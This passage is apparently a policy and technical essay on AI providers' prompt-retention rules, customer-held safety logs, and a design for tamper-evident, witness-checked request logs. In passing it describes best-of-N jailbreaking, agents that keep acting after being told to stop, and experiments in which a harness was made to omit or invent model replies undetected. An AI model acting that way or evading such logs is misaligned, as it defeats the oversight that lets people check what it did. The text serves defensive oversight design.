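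An investigator who got access to the log could check it against Google's usage counts. Google records billing and operational data, such as the number of tokens, even in a project with zero retention for OpenAI's models. But Google keeps both the count and the log, so the comparison would be more useful for detecting carelessness by Google than dishonesty.

A customer can keep its own record of Gemini and Claude use by turning on a separate log in BigQuery, Google's database service. This log is off by default, can be set to keep only a sample of requests, and omits exchanges larger than 10 megabytes. As with the equivalent log on Bedrock, the customer's administrators can switch it off.

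Exceptions are just as hard for outsiders to see. A customer who wants zero retention for an OpenAI model applies through its Google account team. If OpenAI approves, Google turns off content logging for that project within 24 hours, and the customer no longer has to accept the Addendum for it. An exemption for Claude also needs Anthropic's approval, and a side agreement with Google alone would not release a customer from Anthropic's terms. Google both develops and hosts Gemini, so no other company has to approve an exemption.

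## Customers who refused retention, and logs kept in their own clouds

Microsoft began selling Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released it, but soon restricted its own employees' use of it. Customers could get the model through Foundry or GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI coding assistant. In its announcement, Microsoft recommended Fable 5 for tasks such as reviewing contracts and weighing credit risk, but did not mention that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. GitHub (2026), a Microsoft subsidiary, did tell Copilot customers that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models it offered, required data retention so that Anthropic could run its safety classifiers.

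The staff restriction, first reported by The Verge, was a response to the same rule. Microsoft worried that employees would enter customer information or company secrets, and its legal and compliance teams were reviewing how Anthropic handled data, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged something, the company could keep it for up to two years. Flagged material might then be opened during an investigation, which would expose it to a rival company, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. Microsoft also bars employees from using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, partly over data security, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*.

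Microsoft may have been consistent in selling Fable while not letting its own staff use it, because it competes with Anthropic for business customers and most Fable buyers do not. But it was asking customers to accept a condition that its own lawyers had not yet cleared.

Microsoft does not appear to have published the outcome of the review. On 12 June, GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot as part of the same withdrawal that removed it from Bedrock, so for a while the outcome made no practical difference.

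### Who keeps the prompts of Microsoft's customers

Microsoft already had its own retention rule for OpenAI's models, which it operates on Azure. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Simon (2025) asked on Microsoft's help forum whether Azure still stored prompts for up to 30 days, because the sentence saying so had disappeared from its privacy page. A Microsoft moderator replied that it did. Microsoft kept prompts and outputs inside Azure to detect abuse, and OpenAI could not see them. Customers could apply for "modified abuse monitoring" for an Azure subscription, and if Microsoft approved their use case, it stopped storing that subscription's prompts and outputs.

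As the moderator described it in February 2025, Azure's policy was close to a retention condition, because customers without an exemption could not use the models unless Microsoft stored their traffic. Azure stored prompts by default, so some customers may never have noticed. Bedrock, by contrast, makes customers change a setting before they can use Fable.

Claude works differently on Foundry because Anthropic operates it there. In April 2026, before the Fable rule existed, Meyer (2026) asked Microsoft in *Clarification Need* what Anthropic kept. A moderator replied that Microsoft's public documentation did not specify what Anthropic stored or for how long, and that unpublished agreements between the two companies might contain part of the answer. The moderator advised customers not to assume that Anthropic stored nothing.

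The June rule set how long Anthropic would keep the data for Fable. Anthropic told Foundry customers with zero data retention to create a separate Azure subscription for the models that required storage. Microsoft's employees would therefore have been sending their prompts to Anthropic itself.

Anthropic keeps the prompts, but Microsoft runs the entry point through which requests arrive. If Microsoft counts those requests itself, its count is an independent record that could reveal entries missing from the log. On Azure's OpenAI service, the count would not be independent, because Microsoft also keeps the log.

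### Why regulated companies held back

Anthropic's rule changed nothing for most of its customers, because the company already stored their prompts. The rule affected only organisations that had zero data retention, either directly from Anthropic or through a cloud platform, and these were the customers most likely to object.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models, and attributes this to privacy rules, including the General Data Protection Regulation. That regulation does not forbid storage in itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains more specifically that companies would have had to add Anthropic as a trusted data vendor, notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy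 internal rules on storing sensitive material. Securosis adds that European companies would have needed to revisit their legal basis for every task they gave the model.

Many companies accepted that somebody should review suspicious traffic, but objected to Anthropic's staff doing it. A bank's security team may already be allowed to read information that could move a share price, and a drug company's team may be allowed to read safety reports, but outsiders usually aren't. Anthropic had tried to limit this problem by letting only a small group of approved reviewers open conversations, for example after one was flagged, and by recording each access in a log that the reviewers could not change.

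Securosis also doubted that Anthropic could resist demands under the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. A central store of prompts could help investigators catch an official who misuses AI, but it could also help an official abuse power by revealing what journalists, opposition lawyers or foreign companies have been asking.

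### Anthropic moves the log to the customer

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data. Help Net Security notes that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views may not represent the wider market.

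Anthropic still argued that it needed stored data to detect misuse that spans many exchanges. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Misuse of a stolen password can also be hard to detect from a single exchange, because each request may look like ordinary work. Anthropic said only that it needed to store data for "a meaningful period of time". This argument supports keeping some history but, as Help Net Security notes, does not justify 30 days in particular.

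*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the system worked by late November. The customer's prompts and the model's answers go into storage that the customer controls, such as an Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage account. The customer encrypts them with its own keys and decides who may open them. Once the data is there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud host keeps a copy. Automated software then looks for signs of misuse across many exchanges. If it finds any, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security staff then look up the conversations in their own storage and work out what happened.

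The staff then report back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). No employee of Anthropic or the cloud host can read the conversations. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the host runs the monitoring software and the data never leaves its cloud. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud host for storage and for reading and writing the data.

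The Stack reported that customers still had to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but could keep it in their own cloud under their own retention policies. CX Today's headline was less accurate in describing this as dropping the retention requirement.

However, Anthropic temporarily dropped the requirement for eligible customers, promising them zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. On Bedrock, AWS set this exemption to end on 31 December 2026. After that, it will store all of these customers' traffic on the two models for up to 30 days for automated checks. It plans to let them use their own storage and encryption keys.

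For up to four months, some large organisations could use these models on Bedrock without leaving any stored record at AWS. Software still screened each request, but it could not connect requests made on different days. Anthropic had also consulted public-sector customers, so the exemption may have included government bodies. Organisations apply through a form, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access.

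Anthropic opened a public beta of the system to eligible customers on 23 November. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the version of it sold through AWS, as well as Bedrock and Google Cloud. Microsoft's Foundry is due to follow soon. Until then, companies that buy Fable from Microsoft can't use the system, which was designed to meet objections like Microsoft's.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI had announced a similar design on 19 August, 13 days before Anthropic. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, and that OpenAI wanted to continue offering zero retention. It did not name Anthropic, but Axios compared the two companies in the headline of *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's announcement probably increased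 the pressure on Anthropic, although the banks had by then spent months working on Anthropic's design.

OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers cover one exchange at a time. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, extends them to related exchanges. For instance, it could detect someone who repeatedly probes the model's safeguards, or an AI agent that continues to act after being told to stop. Customers can keep the content on their own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

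When the software detects a risk, the customer receives a full alert and OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to take action against the customer. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the conversations. The one exception to the promise of zero retention is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which American law requires it to report.

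In August, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers. It planned to publish a technical paper and begin the rollout in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that until that paper appeared, outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim that software traced patterns across conversations that no employee could read.

### When the customer's leaders are the misusers

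Both designs work well against a thief or a rogue employee. If someone steals an engineer's password and uses Claude to attack other companies, the engineer's employer wants to know and has good reason to act. Its security team also knows things that Anthropic doesn't, such as whether the engineer was on holiday that week.

Logs kept in a customer's own cloud work much less well if the person misusing the model runs the organisation. Suppose the official who asked for officers' career histories, and then for a plan to replace the disloyal ones, is a defence minister whose ministry uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The monitoring software can read both requests because they are in the same store, but it may not flag them. Anthropic's examples of serious misuse are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, whereas the minister's staff are using their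 own passwords for what looks like personnel planning.

If the software raises an alert, the ministry's security team receives it. The minister can order the team to record a false alarm and report that to Anthropic. The ministry also controls the storage and the encryption keys, so the minister could have the conversations deleted or made unreadable. Under ordinary retention on Bedrock, AWS would have had its own copy, and its staff could have read the flagged exchanges.

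The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the record is | Who learns of an alert | Who outside the customer can read the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable on Bedrock, ordinary terms | AWS's storage | AWS | AWS staff |
| Fable on Foundry, ordinary terms | Anthropic's storage | Anthropic | A small group of Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic | Nobody, unless the customer shares them |
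| Private Safety Processing | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity | Nobody, unless the customer shares them |

OpenAI's design is better in this situation because the minister cannot stop the signal from reaching OpenAI. But OpenAI would have only a label and a severity rating, so it would have to decide whether to cut off a defence ministry without seeing what anyone had asked, while the ministry insisted the work was legitimate. OpenAI might reasonably hesitate, since acting on a label alone could also cut off a hospital by mistake.

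The security team still provides some protection, because Forethought points out that helpers might refuse or talk, and the team's members are helpers of this kind. A minister who wants an alert suppressed has to involve at least one analyst, who can read the conversations and might take them to a court or a newspaper. Without monitoring, perhaps nobody else in the ministry would have known about the conversations. This protection is weaker if the minister can choose the analysts.

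Outside supervisors can also ask a bank for its records, and a bank that had deleted them would have to explain why. This makes customer-held logs more acceptable for the companies that shaped Anthropic's design than for a government whose leader is trying to sideline the courts and auditors.

Some changes would help without giving Anthropic or OpenAI the prompts. The monitoring software could send a copy of each alert to someone the customer's leaders do not control, such as a regulator or a parliamentary committee. The provider could also count the requests it has answered, compare that count with the number of entries in the customer's store, and refuse further requests if any entries are missing. Neither company's announcement describes such a check. The count would require customers to keep a readable log while they used the model, but they could still destroy it once they no longer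 needed access.

### What a host gains and loses by insisting on logs

Customers who refuse logging are valuable to hosts. At launch, Microsoft charged $10 per million tokens that Fable 5 read and $50 per million that it wrote. At those prices, a bank whose AI agents read 20 billion tokens a month and wrote two billion would pay $300,000 a month, or $3.6 million a year. The host passes some of this on to Anthropic, but a customer that leaves may also take its other business, such as databases and storage.

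By comparison, storing the text would cost only about $2 a month. At about four characters per token, the bank's 22 billion tokens would take up roughly 88 gigabytes, and storage typically costs two or three cents per gigabyte per month. Reviewing the logs would cost more, but the main drawback for a host that requires them is that it could lose customers who don't want them.

Privacy is also part of what hosts sell. Securosis argued that Bedrock's whole value lay in standing between companies and model developers, and that without this it was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* promoted Bedrock's privacy and reported that customers wanted new models as quickly as possible. A logging condition makes the service less private, and legal review of the condition slows adoption.

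A customer who dislikes one host's condition can often buy the same model elsewhere. Claude is available from Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and switching may require only modest software changes, though security reviews and existing contracts can slow it down. If Amazon alone required logs for Claude Opus 4.8, its customers could move to Google and use the same model without logs.

A host would hesitate to require logs on its own, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a host makes a profit of $1 billion a year from other companies' models, and customers who account for 5% of that profit would leave if it required logs. The host would lose $50 million a year. To justify that loss financially, logging would have to reduce the yearly risk of a $5 billion scandal by one percentage point. If every host required logs, the remaining alternatives would be less attractive,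 so perhaps only 1% of the business would leave. The loss would then be $10 million a year, and a reduction of 0.2 percentage points would justify it.

If someone used a host's cloud to plan a coup, the host could face lawsuits, parliamentary inquiries and a loss of trust among other customers. In the same statement, AWS wrote that it considers its responsibilities to "society as a whole" when it releases models. But most of the harm from a coup would fall on people who have no contract with the host, so its expected losses would be much smaller than theirs. Hosts also have a reason to discard prompts, because stored prompts can leak or become subject to a court order, and keeping them may make it harder for a host to claim that it knew nothing about a customer's plans.

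Anthropic has partly solved this problem for Fable by applying its rule on every platform. Amazon does not lose Fable customers to Google by requiring storage, because Google has to require it too. But Anthropic could still lose customers to a developer with laxer terms, such as OpenAI, which offers zero retention.

### Models that anyone can download

Even if every host and developer followed a logging rule, customers could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bedrock offers four of OpenAI's open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, and AWS exempts them from the storage it applies to OpenAI's other models. A customer who wanted more independence could run an open-weight model on its own hardware or on rented machines, where the host does not normally see the prompts.

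A logging condition on frontier models would miss misuse that a weaker model can handle, if the misuser is willing to set one up. For example, an official could probably use a weaker model to sort thousands of personnel files by likely loyalty. For the most difficult work, such as finding new weaknesses in well-defended computer systems, the best closed models may have an advantage that a misuser would not want to give up.

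Setting up a self-hosted open-weight model takes some effort. A ministry has to find or rent suitable machines and employ people to run it, which creates invoices and potential witnesses. Many people who misuse AI use whatever tool they already have, so logging could catch them even if a determined plotter would avoid it. As open-weight models improve, fewer serious misusers will need to accept logging, and hosts will find it harder to justify losing sales by requiring it.

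### If three hosts acted together

Amazon, Microsoft and Google could try to remove the commercial penalty by agreeing not to serve any customer who refused logging, but competition law makes that risky. Companies are generally free to choose their customers and terms, but Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Hosts compete partly on privacy, so an agreement to stop offering unlogged access would limit that competition, much as an agreement to reduce quality would.

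American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal without looking at their benefits. They would probably weigh a safety rule's effects on competition before judging it, but good intentions would not be enough to justify it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court also ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, supposedly to protect patients from bad decisions about their treatment.

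Hosts would therefore have a weak case if they argued that customers could not be trusted to choose privacy. They would do better to show that shared logging improves the service, for example by detecting stolen passwords across several clouds, and that a less restrictive rule would not work. The second point is harder to prove because Anthropic and OpenAI say their new systems can detect patterns without the companies keeping the customer's content themselves.

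The analysis under European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must bring benefits such as better products or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of them, contain no unnecessary restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. A joint refusal by the three largest hosts could fail the last two conditions. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

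The hosts have safer ways to reach the same result. Each could adopt a logging condition independently, since similar conduct is not illegal without an agreement, but it would risk losing customers. They could also help write an open technical standard and leave each company free to decide whether to require it. A developer can also set the same condition for all its hosts, as Anthropic does. Courts are usually more lenient towards terms between a supplier and its distributors, but that would change if the hosts used the developer to coordinate with each other.

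The hosts could also jointly lobby lawmakers to make logging compulsory. American law generally protects joint lobbying, even by competitors who would benefit from the result. If a law required every host to keep logs, none would need an agreement with its rivals, and customers could no longer avoid the condition by changing hosts within that country. But the government would set the condition and could exempt its own agencies.

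## What a log that outsiders could check would require

Amazon and Google store prompts and answers, but neither gives outsiders a way to check that the records are complete and unaltered. The design proposed below would allow such checks. No large host appears to have adopted it, but its parts already exist separately in web certificate logs, billing systems and research prototypes.

### One request from start to finish

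Suppose an analyst at a defence ministry sends a prompt to a frontier model through a managed model service. The host would then take these steps:

1. It identifies the caller from the analyst's login and notes the account, the model and the time. It also gives the request the next number in a sequence for that account.
2. It computes a hash of the prompt and, once the model has finished, a hash of the answer. A hash is a fingerprint of fixed length, 32 bytes under the common SHA-256 method. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one.
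3. It adds an entry with these hashes and details to an append-only hash tree. The full text goes into separate, encrypted storage.
4. It issues a signed receipt that identifies the entry.
5. Every few minutes, it computes a single hash that summarises the whole tree, known as the root, and sends a signed copy to several independent organisations that act as witnesses.

The software that releases the model's output checks for a valid receipt, as a browser checks for a valid certificate, and blocks the output if there isn't one.

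### How a hash tree exposes changes

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out the rules for such a tree. Their document, also known as RFC 9162, replaces an earlier version, RFC 6962. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. With seven entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                root
              /      \
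         H1234        H567
         /   \        /   \
      H12    H34    H56    H7
      / \    / \    / \
     H1 H2  H3 H4  H5 H6
```

H4 is the hash of entry 4, H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 together, and so on. Before hashing, the log adds one prefix to entries and a different one to pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

An inclusion proof lets an auditor who has an entry check that it is in the tree without seeing any other entry. For entry 4, the proof consists of H3, H12 and H567. The auditor computes H4 from the entry, combines it with H3 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H567. If the result matches the root that the witnesses hold, the entry is in the tree.

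A consistency proof shows that a log has gained new entries without any earlier ones being changed or removed. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, with root H1234, and has seven today. The proof is the single hash H567, because combining it with yesterday's root should give today's root. If the host had altered entry 2 overnight, H1234 would have changed and the proof would fail. Proofs for other log sizes can take more hashes, such as four when a log grows from three entries to seven.

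### Why the root needs witnesses

A dishonest host could keep two trees, showing the ministry one that contains the minister's requests and a court another that leaves them out. Each tree would pass its own inclusion and consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that, without a further mechanism to address this weakness, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a test of tamper detection on a log of 10,000 events. A hash tree exposed every edit, deletion and reordering, but a second version of the history went undetected until the system also stored its hashes outside the log.

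Witnesses can provide that outside record. Each one stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Suppose there are five witnesses and auditors accept only roots with at least four signatures. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so the host would need at least three witnesses to sign both of two conflicting histories. If auditors required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough.

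Witnesses have little work to do and never see the prompts, so a university, a national audit office or a foreign regulator could serve as one. Some witnesses should be outside the country whose officials use the model, because a head of state might be able to pressure all the domestic ones.

### When the receipt must exist

A certificate log's receipt is only a promise to add the certificate later. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate could be in use for up to twice the permitted delay before anyone could find it in the log. For AI requests, the bigger danger is that the host issues a receipt, releases the answer and then loses the record in a crash.

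Beshane (2026) measured how much preventing this slows a logging system in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*. Beshane's prototype records the decisions of software that screens AI requests. When it signed a receipt without waiting for the log entry to reach permanent storage, the typical delay was 0.14 milliseconds and it handled about 27,000 requests a second. When it waited, the delay rose to 16 milliseconds and capacity fell to about 242 requests a second.

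A person waiting several seconds for an answer would not notice another 16 milliseconds. The loss of capacity looks more serious. The prototype writes entries to permanent storage one at a time, and handling a billion requests a day, or about 11,600 a second on average, would take 48 copies of it, and more at busy times. A host could reduce that number by writing many entries in one operation, as databases commonly do.

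Models usually send an answer a few words at a time, but the host can't hash the full text until the model has finished. If the host held the answer back until then, a user who now sees the first words in a second might have to wait half a minute.

A sensible rule would split each record into two entries, one for the prompt and one for the answer. The host would store the prompt's entry permanently and issue a receipt before releasing the first word of the answer. It would add the answer's entry within a stated delay, such as one minute after the model finishes. If the second entry never appeared, the first would still show that someone had sent a request.

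The host also has to decide what happens when the log fails. Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests after a failed write, since carrying on would leave a gap in the log. If a host followed this rule and its log was down 0.1% of the time, it would lose about 43 minutes of service a month. If the host instead kept answering without receipts, anyone who could disrupt the log could get unlogged access. Refusing is safer, and the host can make outages rare by running a second log elsewhere. If the two logs failed independently, each 0.1% of the time, both would be down at once for less than three seconds a month.

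### The cost of a billion requests a day

The table assumes that a prompt and its answer together take up 8 KB, or roughly 2,000 tokens, and that storage costs two to three cents per gigabyte per month.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion proof for one entry | 30 hashes of 32 bytes | 960 bytes |
| Hashes of one day's entries | 1 billion × 32 bytes | 32 GB |
| Full text of one day's requests | 1 billion × 8 KB | 8 TB |
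| Full text kept for 30 days | 30 × 8 TB | 240 TB |
| Monthly cost of storing that text | 240,000 GB × $0.02–0.03 | $4,800–7,200 |

The proof is short because each extra hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with a month's 30 billion entries would need proofs of 35 hashes. Building the tree is also fast enough. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports that a hash-tree system designed for small devices handled more than 130,000 entries a second, about 11 times the average rate needed here.

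The 8 KB assumption is the weakest part of the estimate, because AI agents often resend a long history with each request. If the average were 400 KB, a month's text would cost $240,000 to $360,000 to store, unless the host avoided saving the repeated parts. Even that is small compared with the revenue. Microsoft charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5 at launch. At that price, a billion requests a day of 2,000 tokens each would bring in at least $20 million a day.

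### What Amazon already offers

AWS already provides signed records of model use. CloudTrail records ordinary Bedrock requests by default, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. The records include who made each request, when, from which internet address and to which model. The sample entry on that page contains no prompt or answer. When a model streams its answer, CloudTrail adds a second event afterwards with the number of tokens read and written.

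Customers can set up a trail, a setting that delivers these records to their own storage as log files. CloudTrail also delivers digitally signed digest files, which contain hashes of the log files. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that customers can use these to detect whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file since delivery. The check also detects changes to the digest files, and it is on by default for new trails.

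CloudTrail's digests, which list delivered log files, would make it hard for a minister's staff to tamper with those files unnoticed. If they deleted last Tuesday's log file, the digest would still list it. But the check covers only files that a digest lists, so it can't reveal a request that CloudTrail never recorded. CloudTrail signs the digests with a key that AWS holds, according to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*. AWS could therefore rewrite the history and sign the new version. Sending each digest to outside witnesses as it appeared would make that much harder.

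The large clouds also sell write-once storage. In the strictest mode of Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, even a customer's most senior administrator cannot delete a file before its lock expires, although closing the AWS account removes it. A host could use such a lock to guarantee a minimum retention period, which the current conditions on Bedrock and Google Cloud lack. A 30-day lock followed by automatic deletion would keep the text for 30 days and no longer.

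### Requests that never reach the log

These tools protect the log's integrity but don't show that the log is complete. If the host never adds the minister's request to the tree, checking the tree for alterations won't reveal the omission.

Zhao proves that better signatures cannot show whether the host left a request out of the log. If the minister made a request and the host omitted it, the log would be identical to the one produced if the minister had made no request, so a test that uses only the log must give the same result in both cases. Finding one unlogged request elsewhere proves that a log is incomplete, but proving that it is complete requires an independent record in which every request would have appeared.

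*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in experiments on harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and record what they do. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, and then made the harness falsify its records. It omitted a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times.

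Omissions also happen without anyone intending to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left some of the model's attempted actions out of its log. When a reply contained several actions, the harness rejected it and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Dai and colleagues kept their own second record of the messages between harness and model, and checked it and the harness's record against each other. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The best AI reader, given only the harness's record, found about half of the alterations in a similar set.

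The host can also leave an entry out of search results even though it is in the log. If a court asks for every entry from the ministry, the host might return only 95 out of 100, each with a valid proof. *Notarized Agents* (2026) suggests downloading the whole log and searching it independently, or sending receipts to several separate logs. The account's sequence numbers would also help, because a jump from 41 to 43 would show that the host had withheld an entry.

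### Comparing the log with the meter

A host's billing meter could serve as a second record. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report token use for each request. An auditor could compare those counts with the log.

Comparing totals would not be precise enough to catch missing requests. With a billion requests a day of 2,000 tokens each, an auditor who ignored differences of less than 0.01% could miss about 100,000 requests a day. Totals can also match when individual records do not. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bill can count one genuine receipt twice and leave another out.

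The auditor therefore needs to match the records request by request. Du and colleagues built a system for services in which a broker passes users' requests to a model provider. The broker and the provider both sign each handover, and an auditor checks that each request the provider accepted has exactly one receipt. If the broker leaves a request out, the provider can submit its own signed copy to expose the gap. In tests on five models, the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request, and throughput stayed between 94% and 107% of normal.

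Some of this matching is possible on Bedrock today. Both CloudTrail and the customer's optional log of prompts and answers give each request an identifier, so a company could look for requests that appear in only one of them. It would have to leave out CloudTrail's extra events for streamed answers to avoid counting those requests twice. The comparison could catch an employee who had deleted entries from the company's log, but it would be a weak check on AWS, which produces both records.

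When the same company writes the log and runs the billing meter, an auditor can only check whether the company's two records agree. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this weakness in existing audits of token bills. Ideally, different companies would keep the two records, as Anthropic and Microsoft could on Foundry, because hiding a request would then require both to cooperate. On a managed service such as Bedrock, an outside party would have to operate the meter or at least control its signing key. Billing records would not cover use that nobody pays for, such as a developer's own use of its models.

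### Planted test requests

An auditor could also open ordinary customer accounts, send realistic prompts and later ask for proof that each one is in the log. If the host issued a receipt for a prompt but can't produce the entry, the signed receipt is evidence of the failure. If the host answered without issuing a receipt, the evidence is weaker, because the host could deny that the exchange took place.

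Testing works well against widespread omissions. If the host leaves out 1% of requests at random, a single test has a 1% chance of catching an omission, but 300 tests have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. The number of tests needed is the same whether the host handles a million requests a day or a billion.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *IMMACULATE* to detect providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model or charge for too many tokens. In their example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a test recognises only one in 100 of the bad answers, so an auditor needs about 3,000 tests. They assume that the provider can't distinguish the auditor from other users and that it cheats on at least 10% of requests. The second assumption makes sense for a provider trying to save money, since cheating on only a few requests would save too little to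 justify the risk.

An auditor who sends test requests and checks whether they were logged would not catch a host that exempts one powerful user. Suppose the host skips logging for a minister who sends 1,000 of the day's billion requests. The auditor's tests come from other accounts, so the host logs all of them, and even a billion tests would find nothing. If the host instead omitted one request in a million at random, the auditor would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of hitting an omission. An inspector with an account at the ministry could find out whether the whole ministry was exempt, but not whether the minister's personal account was, and the minister would have no reason to report a missing receipt.

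### Making a secret exemption harder

A better log would record exemptions as well as requests. For example, if each zero-retention exemption on Bedrock created an entry in the tree, an auditor could at least count the exemptions and ask a court or regulator to examine them. The host could still bypass this by changing its software so that the minister's requests never reached the normal check.

Special hardware could make exceptions to logging harder to hide. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that can produce a signed statement of which program it is running. Outside experts could approve a program that releases an answer only after it gets a receipt confirming that the request was logged. A version that exempted a minister would be a different program, so the signed statement would change.

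The hardware exists, but Ansari found that none of the four companies offered this kind of proof through its model service in May 2026, and estimated that adding it could take two to three years. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips and note that many AI data centres use chips without the feature. Even then, the host could run the minister's requests on an unprotected machine with a copy of the model, so outsiders would need to know where every copy was running.

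Other research concerns whether a logged answer is genuine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a record of a model receiving a question does not prove that the model produced the answer next to it. A host could log a harmless answer and send the minister a different one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone with an ordinary computer check that a particular model generated a particular response, without revealing the model's design. Such a proof would make false entries harder to create but would not reveal missing ones. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a hash tree with one entry for each model response, but it too assumes that the system logs every message.

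### Public hashes and private text

A hash does not contain the original text, but someone can use it to confirm a guess. Suppose a newspaper suspects that the minister asked for "a summary of General Novak's career". It could hash that phrase, then hash it again with every other general's name, and look for a match in the log. Beshane warns that hashing does not keep such predictable information confidential.

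The solution is to add a long random string, known as a salt, to the text before hashing it. Nobody can then test a guess at the text without knowing the salt. The host would store a different salt with each text and give the user a copy of the salt with the receipt. It would need to protect names and account numbers in the same way.

The public would not need to see individual hashes. Witnesses can work with the root and the consistency proofs, while auditors receive inclusion proofs for the entries they are checking. The signed root in the certificate standard includes the number of entries, so a host that followed the standard would reveal how many requests it handles. Hosts may consider that number a trade secret, but it would be useful to anyone comparing the log with an independent count.

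Customers should be able to open their own entries, and the host's reviewers need to see exchanges that its software has flagged. For anyone else, the host could split the decryption key with an outside body, such as a court, so that neither could read stored text alone. The log could also record each time someone opens an entry, which would make it harder for officials to search journalists' prompts in secret. Whoever opens an entry can hash the text and compare the result with the tree, so the host can't hand over an edited version unnoticed. A split key would not stop a host from copying prompts while the model is processing them, because the host must handle them unencrypted then unless it uses protected hardware.

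### What is left after 30 days

After 30 days, the host would delete the text and its own copy of the salt. The hash would stay in the tree, because removing it would break later proofs. At a billion requests a day, ten years of hashes would take up about 117 TB and cost $2,300 to $3,500 a month to store at the same prices.

Nobody could recover the text from what was left, but anyone who had kept the text and the salt could still prove that the text was genuine. An analyst at the ministry who saved the minister's request and its salt could take them to a court a year later. The court could check the request against the tree without relying on the host or the ministry, and a forged request would not match.

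*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar property for chat histories. The user and the provider both sign a hash that covers all of the user's conversations. When the user deletes a conversation, the system replaces it with a marker that still commits both sides to what was there. This added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 KB of text.

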